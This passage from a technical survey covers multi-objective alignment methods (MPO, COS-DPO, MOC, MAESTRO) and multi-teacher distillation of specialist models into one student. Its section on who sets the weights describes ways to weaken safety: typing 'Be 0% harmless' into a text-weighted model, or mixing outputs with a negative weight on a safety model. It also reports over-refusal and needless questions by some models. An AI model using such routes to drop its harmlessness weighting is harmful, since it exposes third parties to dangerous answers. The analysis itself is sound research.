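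The algorithm starts with equal weights. At each step it takes a prompt, samples several responses from the reference model, and uses their probabilities under each single-reward model to estimate how log Z changes with each weight. It then multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that lowers log Z and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It returns the average of the weights over all steps. The procedure takes far less compute than RL because it updates only these few weights.

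Before comparing objectives, Wang and colleagues normalise each reward, which turns it into β · log(πᵢ/π_ref). Substituting this into the MPO objective shows that MPO minimises its policy's largest KL divergence from any single-reward model. The "worst served" objective is therefore the one whose single-reward model is furthest from the policy. This is a reasonable definition of fairness, but it does not give every objective the same score or give more weight to avoiding serious harm than to being funny.

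In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared MPO's responses with the reference model's. With β = 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate on any objective was 53.1%, compared with 50.0% for soups with equal weights and 46.1% for RL that maximised the lowest reward. With β = 0.1, the lowest rates were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6% respectively, and all three models lost to the reference more often than they won on helpfulness. MPO had the highest minimum win rate in both settings, as intended, but with β = 0.1 the soup had a higher average over the three objectives (53.5% to 51.2%). In that setting, MPO gave the humour model almost no weight because the harmlessness model already earned a high humour reward.

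### One model that takes the weights as input

A model can also learn to respond to the weights directly. The developer varies the weights throughout one training run, gives the model the current weights as input, and uses them to compute its reward.

COS-DPO, presented at UAI in 2025, does this without generating any responses. At each training step, it draws random positive weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. It then takes a gradient step on the sum of the objectives' DPO losses, each multiplied by its weight. A small network turns the weights into a mask over eight trainable vectors, which the language model processes as if they were tokens in front of the prompt.

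Ren and colleagues tested COS-DPO with two objectives on a safety dataset. On GPT-2, it reached a hypervolume of 0.194, compared with 0.177 for eleven separate runs, and took 9% as long. On Alpaca-7B, it also took 9% as long, but its front was no better (0.1689 compared with 0.1687). They computed these fronts from the models' losses on preference pairs, so the results do not show how much the generated responses changed.

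Ren and colleagues also show how to choose the strength of the KL penalty after training. Averaging the model's scores with those of the base model doubles β. In the example, this halves the log-odds from 2 to 1, so the policy gives A 73% of the time instead of 88%. They confirmed the effect on a model that ranks search results.

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which He and colleagues published in TMLR in 2026, uses RL and writes the weights into the prompt with special markers. Each training step works as follows:

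1. Draw a batch of prompts and pair each with one of eleven sets of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).
2. Generate responses and score them with every reward model.
3. Compute an update that raises the weighted reward and another that brings the normalised rewards closer to the weights themselves.
4. Combine the two updates with the shortest-mixture rule from MGDA, using a shortcut similar to PAMA's.

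He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on a single GPU. For humour and helpfulness, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2, about twice that of soups or separate runs. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lead over separate runs was much smaller, 10.2 to 9.0.

COS-DPO and MOC both fix the distribution of objective weights before training. Lee and colleagues found that the best distribution depends on the objectives. Of three fixed distributions, one that favoured balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Their October 2026 method, MAESTRO, lets an adversary change the distribution during training. The model receives the objective weights in plain language, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a description of each objective.

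In each round, MAESTRO draws eight sets of weights from the current Dirichlet distribution, generates a response for each, and ranks the responses on every reward. It then shifts the distribution towards weights that led to low weighted ranks. Finally, it draws 64 new prompts with weights from the updated distribution and trains the policy on the weighted rewards with PPO.

The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five random seeds on Llama-2 7B and the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) writes target scores into the prompt and trains with SFT, while Panacea builds the reward weights into the model's layers.

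| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 1.48 |

Eleven separate runs took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO's lead on the two assistant tasks was much larger than the variation between seeds, but it matched Bone Soups on summaries. MAESTRO also stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, whereas RiC's front collapsed.

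The adversary accounts for only part of this. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the same training with the best fixed distribution came fairly close to the results with the adversary, which helped much more with humour. The adversary also picks weights where the policy scores low, even if no policy could score higher there. In the example with A and B, a perfect policy scores 1 at either extreme and 0.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would keep returning to equal weights.

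Training a model to follow weights doesn't always work. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also puts the weights in the prompt, the model hardly responded to them, even after a search over training settings. The original experiments used a larger model and updated all of its parameters.

### What each approach costs

| | Averaging parameters | Mixing outputs | Weights as input |
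|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run per objective | One run per objective | One run |
| Computation per token | One model | Every single-reward model | One model |
| Models in memory | One per weighting in use | Every single-reward model | One |
| Adding an objective | Train one more model | Train one more model | Train again |

When the single-reward models are small sets of added parameters on a shared base, mixing outputs needs much less memory, but every one of those models still has to run for each token. Models that take the reward weights as input have the clearest advantage for a provider whose users all want different weights, because one copy can serve everyone. Averaging and mixing suit a developer who already has the single-reward models or expects to add objectives later. MPO also has to learn its weights again whenever an objective is added.

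### Whether the model follows the weights

He and colleagues measured control with a rank correlation, which is 1 when a higher weight on an objective always shifts the balance of the rewards towards it. MOC and the separate runs both scored 1.00 on both pairs of rewards, and soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, so the measure barely separates the methods. It also ignores how far the balance moves, so a model whose behaviour barely changed between weights of 0.1 and 0.9 could still score 1.

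A model that follows the weights exactly may also surprise the user. The product formula, COS-DPO and MAESTRO all use a weight as a coefficient in a weighted sum. With β = 0.1, the best policy for a weight of 0.7 produces A 98% of the time, which is probably not what a user means by 70%.

MOC uses each weight as a target for its reward. It rescales the rewards so that a weight of 1 corresponds to the running average, 0.5 to one standard deviation below it, and 0 to two below. One part of the update moves each reward toward its target, so it pushes down a reward that exceeds the target, even if the model could do well on both objectives. The other part pushes the weighted reward up, so the final score depends on how the two parts balance.

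Gu, Wang and colleagues argue in *ParetoHqD* that weighted sums represent preferences badly, because two responses with very different scores can have the same sum. They turn the weights into a line through reward space and fine-tune on good responses near it. This avoids training on a mixture of very helpful and very harmless examples when the user wanted something in between, but it requires training a separate model for each preference.

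On Lee and colleagues' summary task, many of the requested weightings scored worse on both rewards than other weightings of the same model. The two rewards hardly conflicted, so there was little trade-off to control, and a user who changed the weighting could have made the summaries worse on both.

### Small models, similar rewards

Nearly all of these experiments used some combination of helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, and the quality and accuracy of summaries. Most used Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used newer Qwen3 models, but only with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and on the same two kinds of task. Ren and colleagues tested five objectives at once, but in a small model that ranks search results. Lee and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens.

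These rewards all apply to the same response, which is where a choice of weights makes most sense. Chat, reasoning and code mostly involve different prompts, so a user gains nothing from trading one against another. The useful question is whether one model can keep all three abilities at every setting of its style and safety weights, and these experiments do not answer it. The only test here that included code is Shi and colleagues' mixture of three models, where equal weights damaged coding. Long reasoning also gives small errors in each token's probability more chances to add up. (Merging models trained for different tasks raises its own problems.)

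### Who should choose the point

A model with adjustable reward weights needs a rule about who may adjust them: the developer, the operator who builds a product on the model, or the user. Length and humour mainly affect the user, so there is little reason for anyone else to fix them, though an operator may need to narrow the range, for example in a tutoring service for children. Lowering the weight on harmlessness may hurt someone other than the person who lowers it, so the developer should set a minimum that neither operators nor users can override.

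Whether such a minimum holds depends partly on how the weights enter the model. MAESTRO takes them as ordinary text, so a user could type "Be 0% harmless" unless the developer also trains the model to ignore weights from users. COS-DPO feeds them in through a separate network that a typed prompt can't control. Mixing outputs gives the most freedom to anyone who has the models. Shi and colleagues put a weight of 5 on a model trained for helpfulness and −4 on one trained for safety. Although nobody had trained a harmful model, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture gave enthusiastic answers to dangerous questions.

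A minimum weight also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because the same weight can produce very different behaviour with another β or reward scale. The developer has to measure harm at the most permissive setting allowed. The most cautious setting needs testing too. When asked which animals someone could hunt for fun, MAESTRO's model refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, it listed several animals and advised checking local laws and getting a licence.

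During training, Meta-Aligner uses a small network to propose weights for each prompt. Xu and colleagues train this network partly to match targets computed from the rewards of the model's own responses, which give more weight to whichever objective scored higher. For example, if the model answers a dangerous question in full, the response may score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, and the target then puts most of the weight on helpfulness.

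## Training specialists and distilling them into one model

Many technical reports from 2026 describe the same way to build one model that does well at chat, mathematics and code. Developers train a separate specialist for each task or group of tasks, then train one student to imitate the right specialist on each prompt. The second step is usually multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that learned from seven specialists. The MNN Team's *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 300 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone, that learned from four.

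Because each specialist trains on its own rewards, nobody has to decide how many points of chat quality a passed unit test is worth. But distillation reintroduces weights. Whether MOPD is worthwhile seems to depend on how far the specialists have moved from their shared starting model.

### One mixed run, a sequence of runs, or specialists

The simplest alternative is a single RL run on prompts from every task. The MNN Team decided against this because such a run "must reconcile potentially competing updates". Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* that some tasks have much larger gradients than others without improving any faster. They also note that each trial of a mixed run can take about as much compute as training all the specialists. If one reward is faulty, a developer with specialists can retrain only the affected one and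 repeat the distillation.

Another alternative is to train on the domains in sequence. The MNN Team objects that the final model may then depend on the order, but gives no measurements. The damage that NVIDIA and Cai and colleagues saw when they trained in stages supports the concern.

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives another reason for using MOPD. It describes a "see-saw effect" when specialists' parameters are averaged or a model goes through SFT on several domains in sequence, in which "improving one domain may degrade another". The claim is about those two methods, so it is not an argument against mixed RL.

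Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, directly compared a mixed run with specialists. They used four starting models and two sets of three tasks. The varied set contained maths, instruction following and database queries. The agent set contained database queries, household tasks in a text-based simulation and online shopping. They trained a specialist for each task with RL, then measured what share of the specialists' total gain a single model could recover. The starting model scores 0%, and a model that matches the specialists' total gain scores 100%.

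| Starting model | Tasks | Mixed RL | Merged parameters | SFT on specialists' responses | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Varied | 92.3% | 86.2% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agent | 101.9% | 88.3% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Varied | 93.2% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Agent | 92.7% | 77.6% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Varied | 103.5% | 101.8% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
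| Qwen3.5-4B | Agent | 102.6% | 86.8% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Varied | 102.3% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent | 100.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Mixed RL beat MOPD in five of the eight comparisons and recovered slightly more on average, 98.6% against 97.4%. Scores on tasks outside the training set fell by an average of 1.1 points with mixed RL and 2.5 with MOPD. Many of the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between runs, but there is no sign that mixed RL is generally worse. The comparisons cover only three tasks at a time and models of up to 8 billion parameters, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* mixes about fifteen tasks. With that many tasks, the strongest argument for specialists may be that separate teams can work on them at the same time.

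### How MOPD works

1. Developers make several copies of one checkpoint and train each copy on its own task, with its own prompts, rewards and settings.
2. The student, usually another copy of that checkpoint, receives a batch of prompts from all the tasks and writes its own responses.
3. A label on each prompt determines which specialist reads the response. At every position, the specialist calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
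4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The loss is

L(θ) = Σₖ pₖ · E[ (1/|y|) · Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ πₖ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where pₖ is the share of prompts from task k, x is one of those prompts, and y is the student's response, which is |y| tokens long. The student is π_θ, the specialist is πₖ, and y_<t is the part of the response before position t. The loss contains no reward. Everything the student learns about the task comes from the specialist's probabilities.

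Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's. A version that takes less compute uses only the token that the student generated, with ln(πₖ/π_θ) as that token's advantage. This is +0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. Both versions give the student a signal at every token, whereas a unit test gives one result for a whole program.

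SFT on a specialist's responses minimises the forward KL, KL(πₖ ‖ π_θ), which becomes very large if the student assigns almost no probability to something the specialist writes. This pushes the student to cover every way the specialist might respond. MOPD uses the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ πₖ), which penalises the student for writing something the specialist almost never would. The KL penalty uses the same direction. With the reverse KL, the student can learn one of the specialist's approaches and leave out the rest, which is useful when a single network has to imitate several specialists.

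When the student learns from its own responses, a long response can become unlike anything the specialist saw in training, which makes the specialist's probabilities a poor guide. The KwaiKAT Team therefore starts with SFT on the specialists' responses. During MOPD, it reduces the weight of tokens where the student's and specialist's most likely next tokens overlap little, and ignores the rest of a response if the mismatch persists.

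### What happens to the two kinds of conflict

MOPD trains one student to behave like a set of specialists, each on its own prompts. The specialists have separate parameters, so training the maths specialist can't damage the chat specialist. The student uses the same parameters for every task, so distilling maths can worsen its chat responses, but distillation from the chat specialist corrects this on the next batch of chat prompts. The targets don't conflict as long as the student can distinguish the tasks and has enough capacity.

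The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a 501-billion-parameter student model distilled from an agent specialist, trained for reasoning and agent tasks such as coding, and an alignment specialist, trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The student scored 67.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 62.2 for the agent specialist. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, it scored 79.3, compared with 77.3 for the alignment specialist. It fell furthest behind on DeepSWE, another coding test, where it scored 40.2 against a specialist's 43.4.

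The Reflection Team also checked for "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one specialist or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. Performance did not drop significantly when the team put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts. However, models sometimes did not respond to small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment specialist.

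Objectives can still conflict on the same prompt. Each specialist's training settles these conflicts, and the student copies the resulting compromise. Beam's alignment specialist, for example, learned from a judge that compared its answers with reference answers. The Reflection Team multiplied the judge's score by penalties for padding, unnecessary questions and unwarranted refusals, then subtracted a penalty for length. How thoroughly Beam explains a mortgage therefore depends partly on the size of the length penalty.

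Interference can also occur within a single specialist. Some of the alignment specialist's tasks required it to ask a simulated customer for missing information, and it began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The penalty for such questions reduced this behavior.

On some prompts, both of Beam's specialists supervise the student. The Reflection Team picks one at random for each response, with equal chances for instruction following and long documents, and with 60% for the agent specialist on some tool-use data. If r is the agent specialist's probability, the average loss at a given position is

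r · KL(π ‖ π_agent) + (1 − r) · KL(π ‖ π_align)

and the token probabilities that minimise it are proportional to π_agent^r · π_align^(1−r). This is the same product that Shi and colleagues used to mix models' outputs, with r as the weight. Suppose the agent specialist would begin a brief answer 20% of the time and the alignment specialist 90% of the time. With equal chances, the best student does so 60% of the time, and with 60% for the agent specialist, 51% of the time. On these prompts, the routing probability is a hand-set weight on a same-prompt conflict.

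### Merging during distillation

MOPD can fail when the student is too unlike a specialist to benefit from its corrections. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) made five specialists from a version of Qwen3-4B, using SFT for medicine, law and tool use, and RL for finance and instruction following. After plain MOPD, the student scored 74.3% on finance, almost matching the specialist's 75.0%. On a customer-service test of tool use, it scored only 7.9%, up from 5.3% before training, while the specialist scored 66.7%.

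Their solution, Iterative Merging for MOPD (IM-MOPD), brings the student closer to the specialists by changing its parameters directly. Let τₖ be the difference between specialist k's parameters and those of the starting model. The student begins at

θ = θ_start + (τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + τ₄ + τ₅)/5

which is the average of the five specialists. After every 25 MOPD updates, the algorithm measures on validation prompts how much of each specialist's gain the student has recovered. If the figure for a domain is 60% or less, it adds another 0.3 · τₖ to the student's parameters, and MOPD continues from there. A domain that needs two corrections thus goes from a coefficient of 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8. The coefficients can add up to more than 1, unlike those in an average.

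The 60% threshold works somewhat like a floor, since a domain's coefficient keeps rising until the student's recovery reaches it. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the coefficient never decreases.

The average recovery over the five domains was 42.8% with plain MOPD, 53.8% when the student started from the average of the specialists, and 86.9% with IM-MOPD. The score on tool use rose to 69.3%, slightly above the specialist's. Spreading the additions over the run helped. With the same total coefficients, recovery was 79.0% when Kim and colleagues added everything at the start and 23.3% when they added it after a plain MOPD run.

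A student's score before distillation poorly predicts its score afterwards. Students that began with SFT on the specialists' responses scored higher on tool use at first than one that began with a merge, but lower after MOPD. Adding parameters partway through could also lower scores at first but lead to higher scores 50 updates later. Kim and colleagues found that the specialists were better at continuing text started by the merged student, which may be why that student learned more from them.

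### Six specialists that had moved far away

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested these methods on six specialists trained with large-scale SFT and then RL. The starting model was Kuaishou's version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which handles text, images and video. The specialists covered instruction following, visual perception, business tasks with tools, business understanding, general reasoning and domain reasoning.

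| Model | Average score | Share of specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| SFT on specialists' correct responses | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Parameter averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| IM-MOPD | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| New recipe before refinement | 73.36 | 91.3% |
| Full new recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because the specialists were only 3.57 points better than the starting model on average. The full recipe's lead over IM-MOPD is 0.62 points. Liang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and they measured four of the six capabilities only on internal benchmarks. The 2.4-point gap between the full recipe and plain MOPD is more convincing.

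The recipe changes plain MOPD in four ways. The student starts from the average of the original model and all six specialists. It trains on prompts where the specialist beats the original model, and later retries the ones it got wrong. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher, which limits how far the student can drift. Each teacher has equal weight in the loss. Before refinement, the recipe recovered 91.3% of the gain. This fell to 77.4% with random prompts, 71.4% when the student started from the original model, and 60.8% without the frozen teacher.

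Liang and colleagues measure how close two models are by comparing their 32 most likely next tokens at each position of the student's responses. Before training, the starting model shared 85.5% of these tokens with the perception specialist but only 68.8% with the general-reasoning specialist. Averaging the parameters raised the overlap on every task, by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. However, scores on general reasoning and business tasks with tools fell slightly below the starting model's, so the averaged model was better as a starting point than as a final model.

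General reasoning was still behind after the main run, so Liang and colleagues averaged the student with the general-reasoning specialist and trained for ten more updates. The general-reasoning and domain-reasoning specialists served as teachers for their own tasks, while a frozen copy of the student from before the merge helped preserve performance on the other four. The general-reasoning score rose from 76.76 to 78.90, while business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by slightly less than a point. The refinement took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 550 for the main run.

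The recipe's lead over IM-MOPD was also small on the public Qwen3-4B setting from Kim and colleagues. The full recipe recovered 97.5%, with an average score of 70.4, and IM-MOPD recovered 94.1%, with an average score of 69.5. Plain MOPD recovered only 71.0%, and parameter averaging recovered 26.1%.

Plain MOPD scored 7.9% on a tool-use test in Kim and colleagues' paper but 52.6% on the same test in Liang and colleagues' paper, probably because the two papers used different versions of the loss. Kim and colleagues used a policy-gradient version, which usually scores only the token that the student wrote, while Liang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the specialist's 32 most likely tokens plus all other tokens combined. In the six-specialist experiment, scoring only the written token reduced the recipe's recovery from 91.3% to 72.6%.

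### Where the weights return

In MOPD, as in SFT and RL, averaging the loss over all tokens gives more weight to tasks with long responses. The table shows how this would divide the loss among the six specialists if every task had the same number of prompts and the same average loss per token.

| Task | Average response, tokens | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 5,500 | 30% |
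| Business tasks with tools | 5,400 | 30% |
| Instruction following | 2,800 | 15% |
| Business understanding | 2,000 | 11% |
| Domain reasoning | 1,300 | 7% |
| Visual perception | 1,100 | 6% |

General reasoning would have five times the influence of perception, although nobody chose that ratio. The shares also change during training as responses get longer or shorter. Liang and colleagues avoid this by averaging first within each response, then over each specialist's prompts, then over the specialists. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the recovered gain fell from 91.3% to 60.7%.

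Perception lost only 0.27 points, even though its responses are short. Business tasks with tools had the largest share of the training loss, yet their score fell by 3.1 points, almost half of the total drop across the six tasks, and ended below the starting model's. A larger share evidently does not guarantee better learning. Long responses may contain more stretches where the specialist's training signal is unreliable, a problem the KwaiKAT Team tries to limit, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

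Developers use both kinds of average. The MNN Team averages within each response first, while the Reflection Team averages over all tokens. Beam still came close to its specialists, so token averaging does not always cause serious damage. But Beam had only two specialists, and its student had already learned from their responses through SFT.

Equal weights are also a choice of mixture, and they keep giving a full share of the loss to a specialist that has little left to teach. Liang and colleagues still prefer them to adaptive weights because the signs that a task has levelled off are noisy, and because a task under its specialist's full supervision can recover if its performance drops. Adapting the mixture of prompts during training recovered 89.2% of the gain, slightly less than equal weights did. Liang and colleagues have since used the recipe with dozens of specialists. At that scale,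 training long enough for the slowest tasks takes a lot of compute, and they consider it an open problem how to divide the training budget.

The measure of success also weights the domains. Liang and colleagues divide the student's total gain by the specialists' total gain, so domains with larger gains count for more. In the public Qwen3-4B setting, tool use makes up 46% of the specialists' total and medicine 8%. Kim and colleagues calculate the share of the gain recovered in each domain and then average the shares, so each domain counts for 20%. Their IM-MOPD run scores 86.9% by their own measure, but the same benchmark results give about 95% by Liang and colleagues' measure. A student that matched the specialists in every other domain but gained nothing in medicine would score about 92% by Liang and colleagues' measure and 80% by Kim and colleagues'.

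### When cheaper methods are enough

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, SFT on the specialists' responses recovered 97.0% of the gain on average, compared with 97.4% for MOPD. With Qwen3-8B, SFT took 26 GPU-hours on the varied tasks and 18 on the agent tasks, while MOPD took 383 and 416. Most of MOPD's time went to generating the student's responses. The SFT figures exclude the time needed to generate the specialists' responses, which only has to be done once.

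SFT needed careful preparation to do this well. Xie and colleagues kept only the specialists' successful responses, which raised recovery by 6.5 to 7 percentage points. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the choice of rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Weak SFT baselines may explain part of MOPD's reported advantage. The earlier study *Open-MOPD* reported 31.2 for on-policy distillation and 25.7 for SFT. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered responses and tuned learning rates, the scores were 32.6 and 32.1.

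Merging parameters takes only minutes on an ordinary processor, plus some evaluation to choose the settings. It recovered 99.0% of the gain with Qwen3-8B but 87.3% with Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over both sets of tasks. Merging also worked better on the varied tasks than on the agent tasks, where the specialists' skills overlapped more. The worst result was 77.6%, for Ministral-3-3B on the agent tasks.

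These results seem to contradict those of Liang and colleagues, who recovered only 10.7% with SFT and 24.1% with parameter averaging. Their explanation is that specialists trained only with RL stay close to the starting model, while large-scale SFT moves them further away. This fits the results, as well as the trouble plain MOPD had with the SFT-trained tool-use specialist in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But none of these experiments varies the distance from the starting model while keeping the models and tasks the same.

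The SFT baseline in *Branch and Consolidate* may also have been too weak. Liang and colleagues filtered the specialists' responses for correctness, but they trained every method at the learning rate they had chosen for MOPD. Xie and colleagues found that methods based on the specialists' responses needed a rate about five times as high as on-policy methods. A higher rate for SFT might therefore have narrowed the gap, though it is hard to say by how much.

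The choice between SFT and MOPD is also different when the specialists are larger than the student. Xie and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter specialists for the agent tasks into Qwen3-1.7B. SFT recovered 99.3% of the specialists' gain and MOPD only 73.3%, but scores on tasks outside the training set fell by 14.8 points with SFT and 3.3 with MOPD.

The two methods also work well together. Wang and colleagues trained four RL specialists from Qwen3-30B-A3B, for two kinds of customer service and two puzzle games. They measured the share of tasks on which a model succeeded four times in a row. In telecom support, the specialist scored 76.4%. A student trained with SFT on that specialist's responses alone reached 74.7%, but one trained on all four specialists' responses reached 65.8%, so the drop came from combining tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the student could not cover all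 the different ways the four specialists respond. On-policy distillation without SFT on the specialists' responses reached 72.2%, and doing that SFT first raised the score to 74.7%.

The Reflection Team got a similar result with Beam. SFT on the specialists' responses did not fully match the performance of both specialists, and MOPD closed most of the remaining gap. A developer who has already generated those responses can run SFT first, check each task separately, and use MOPD only if performance on some tasks still lags behind the specialists.
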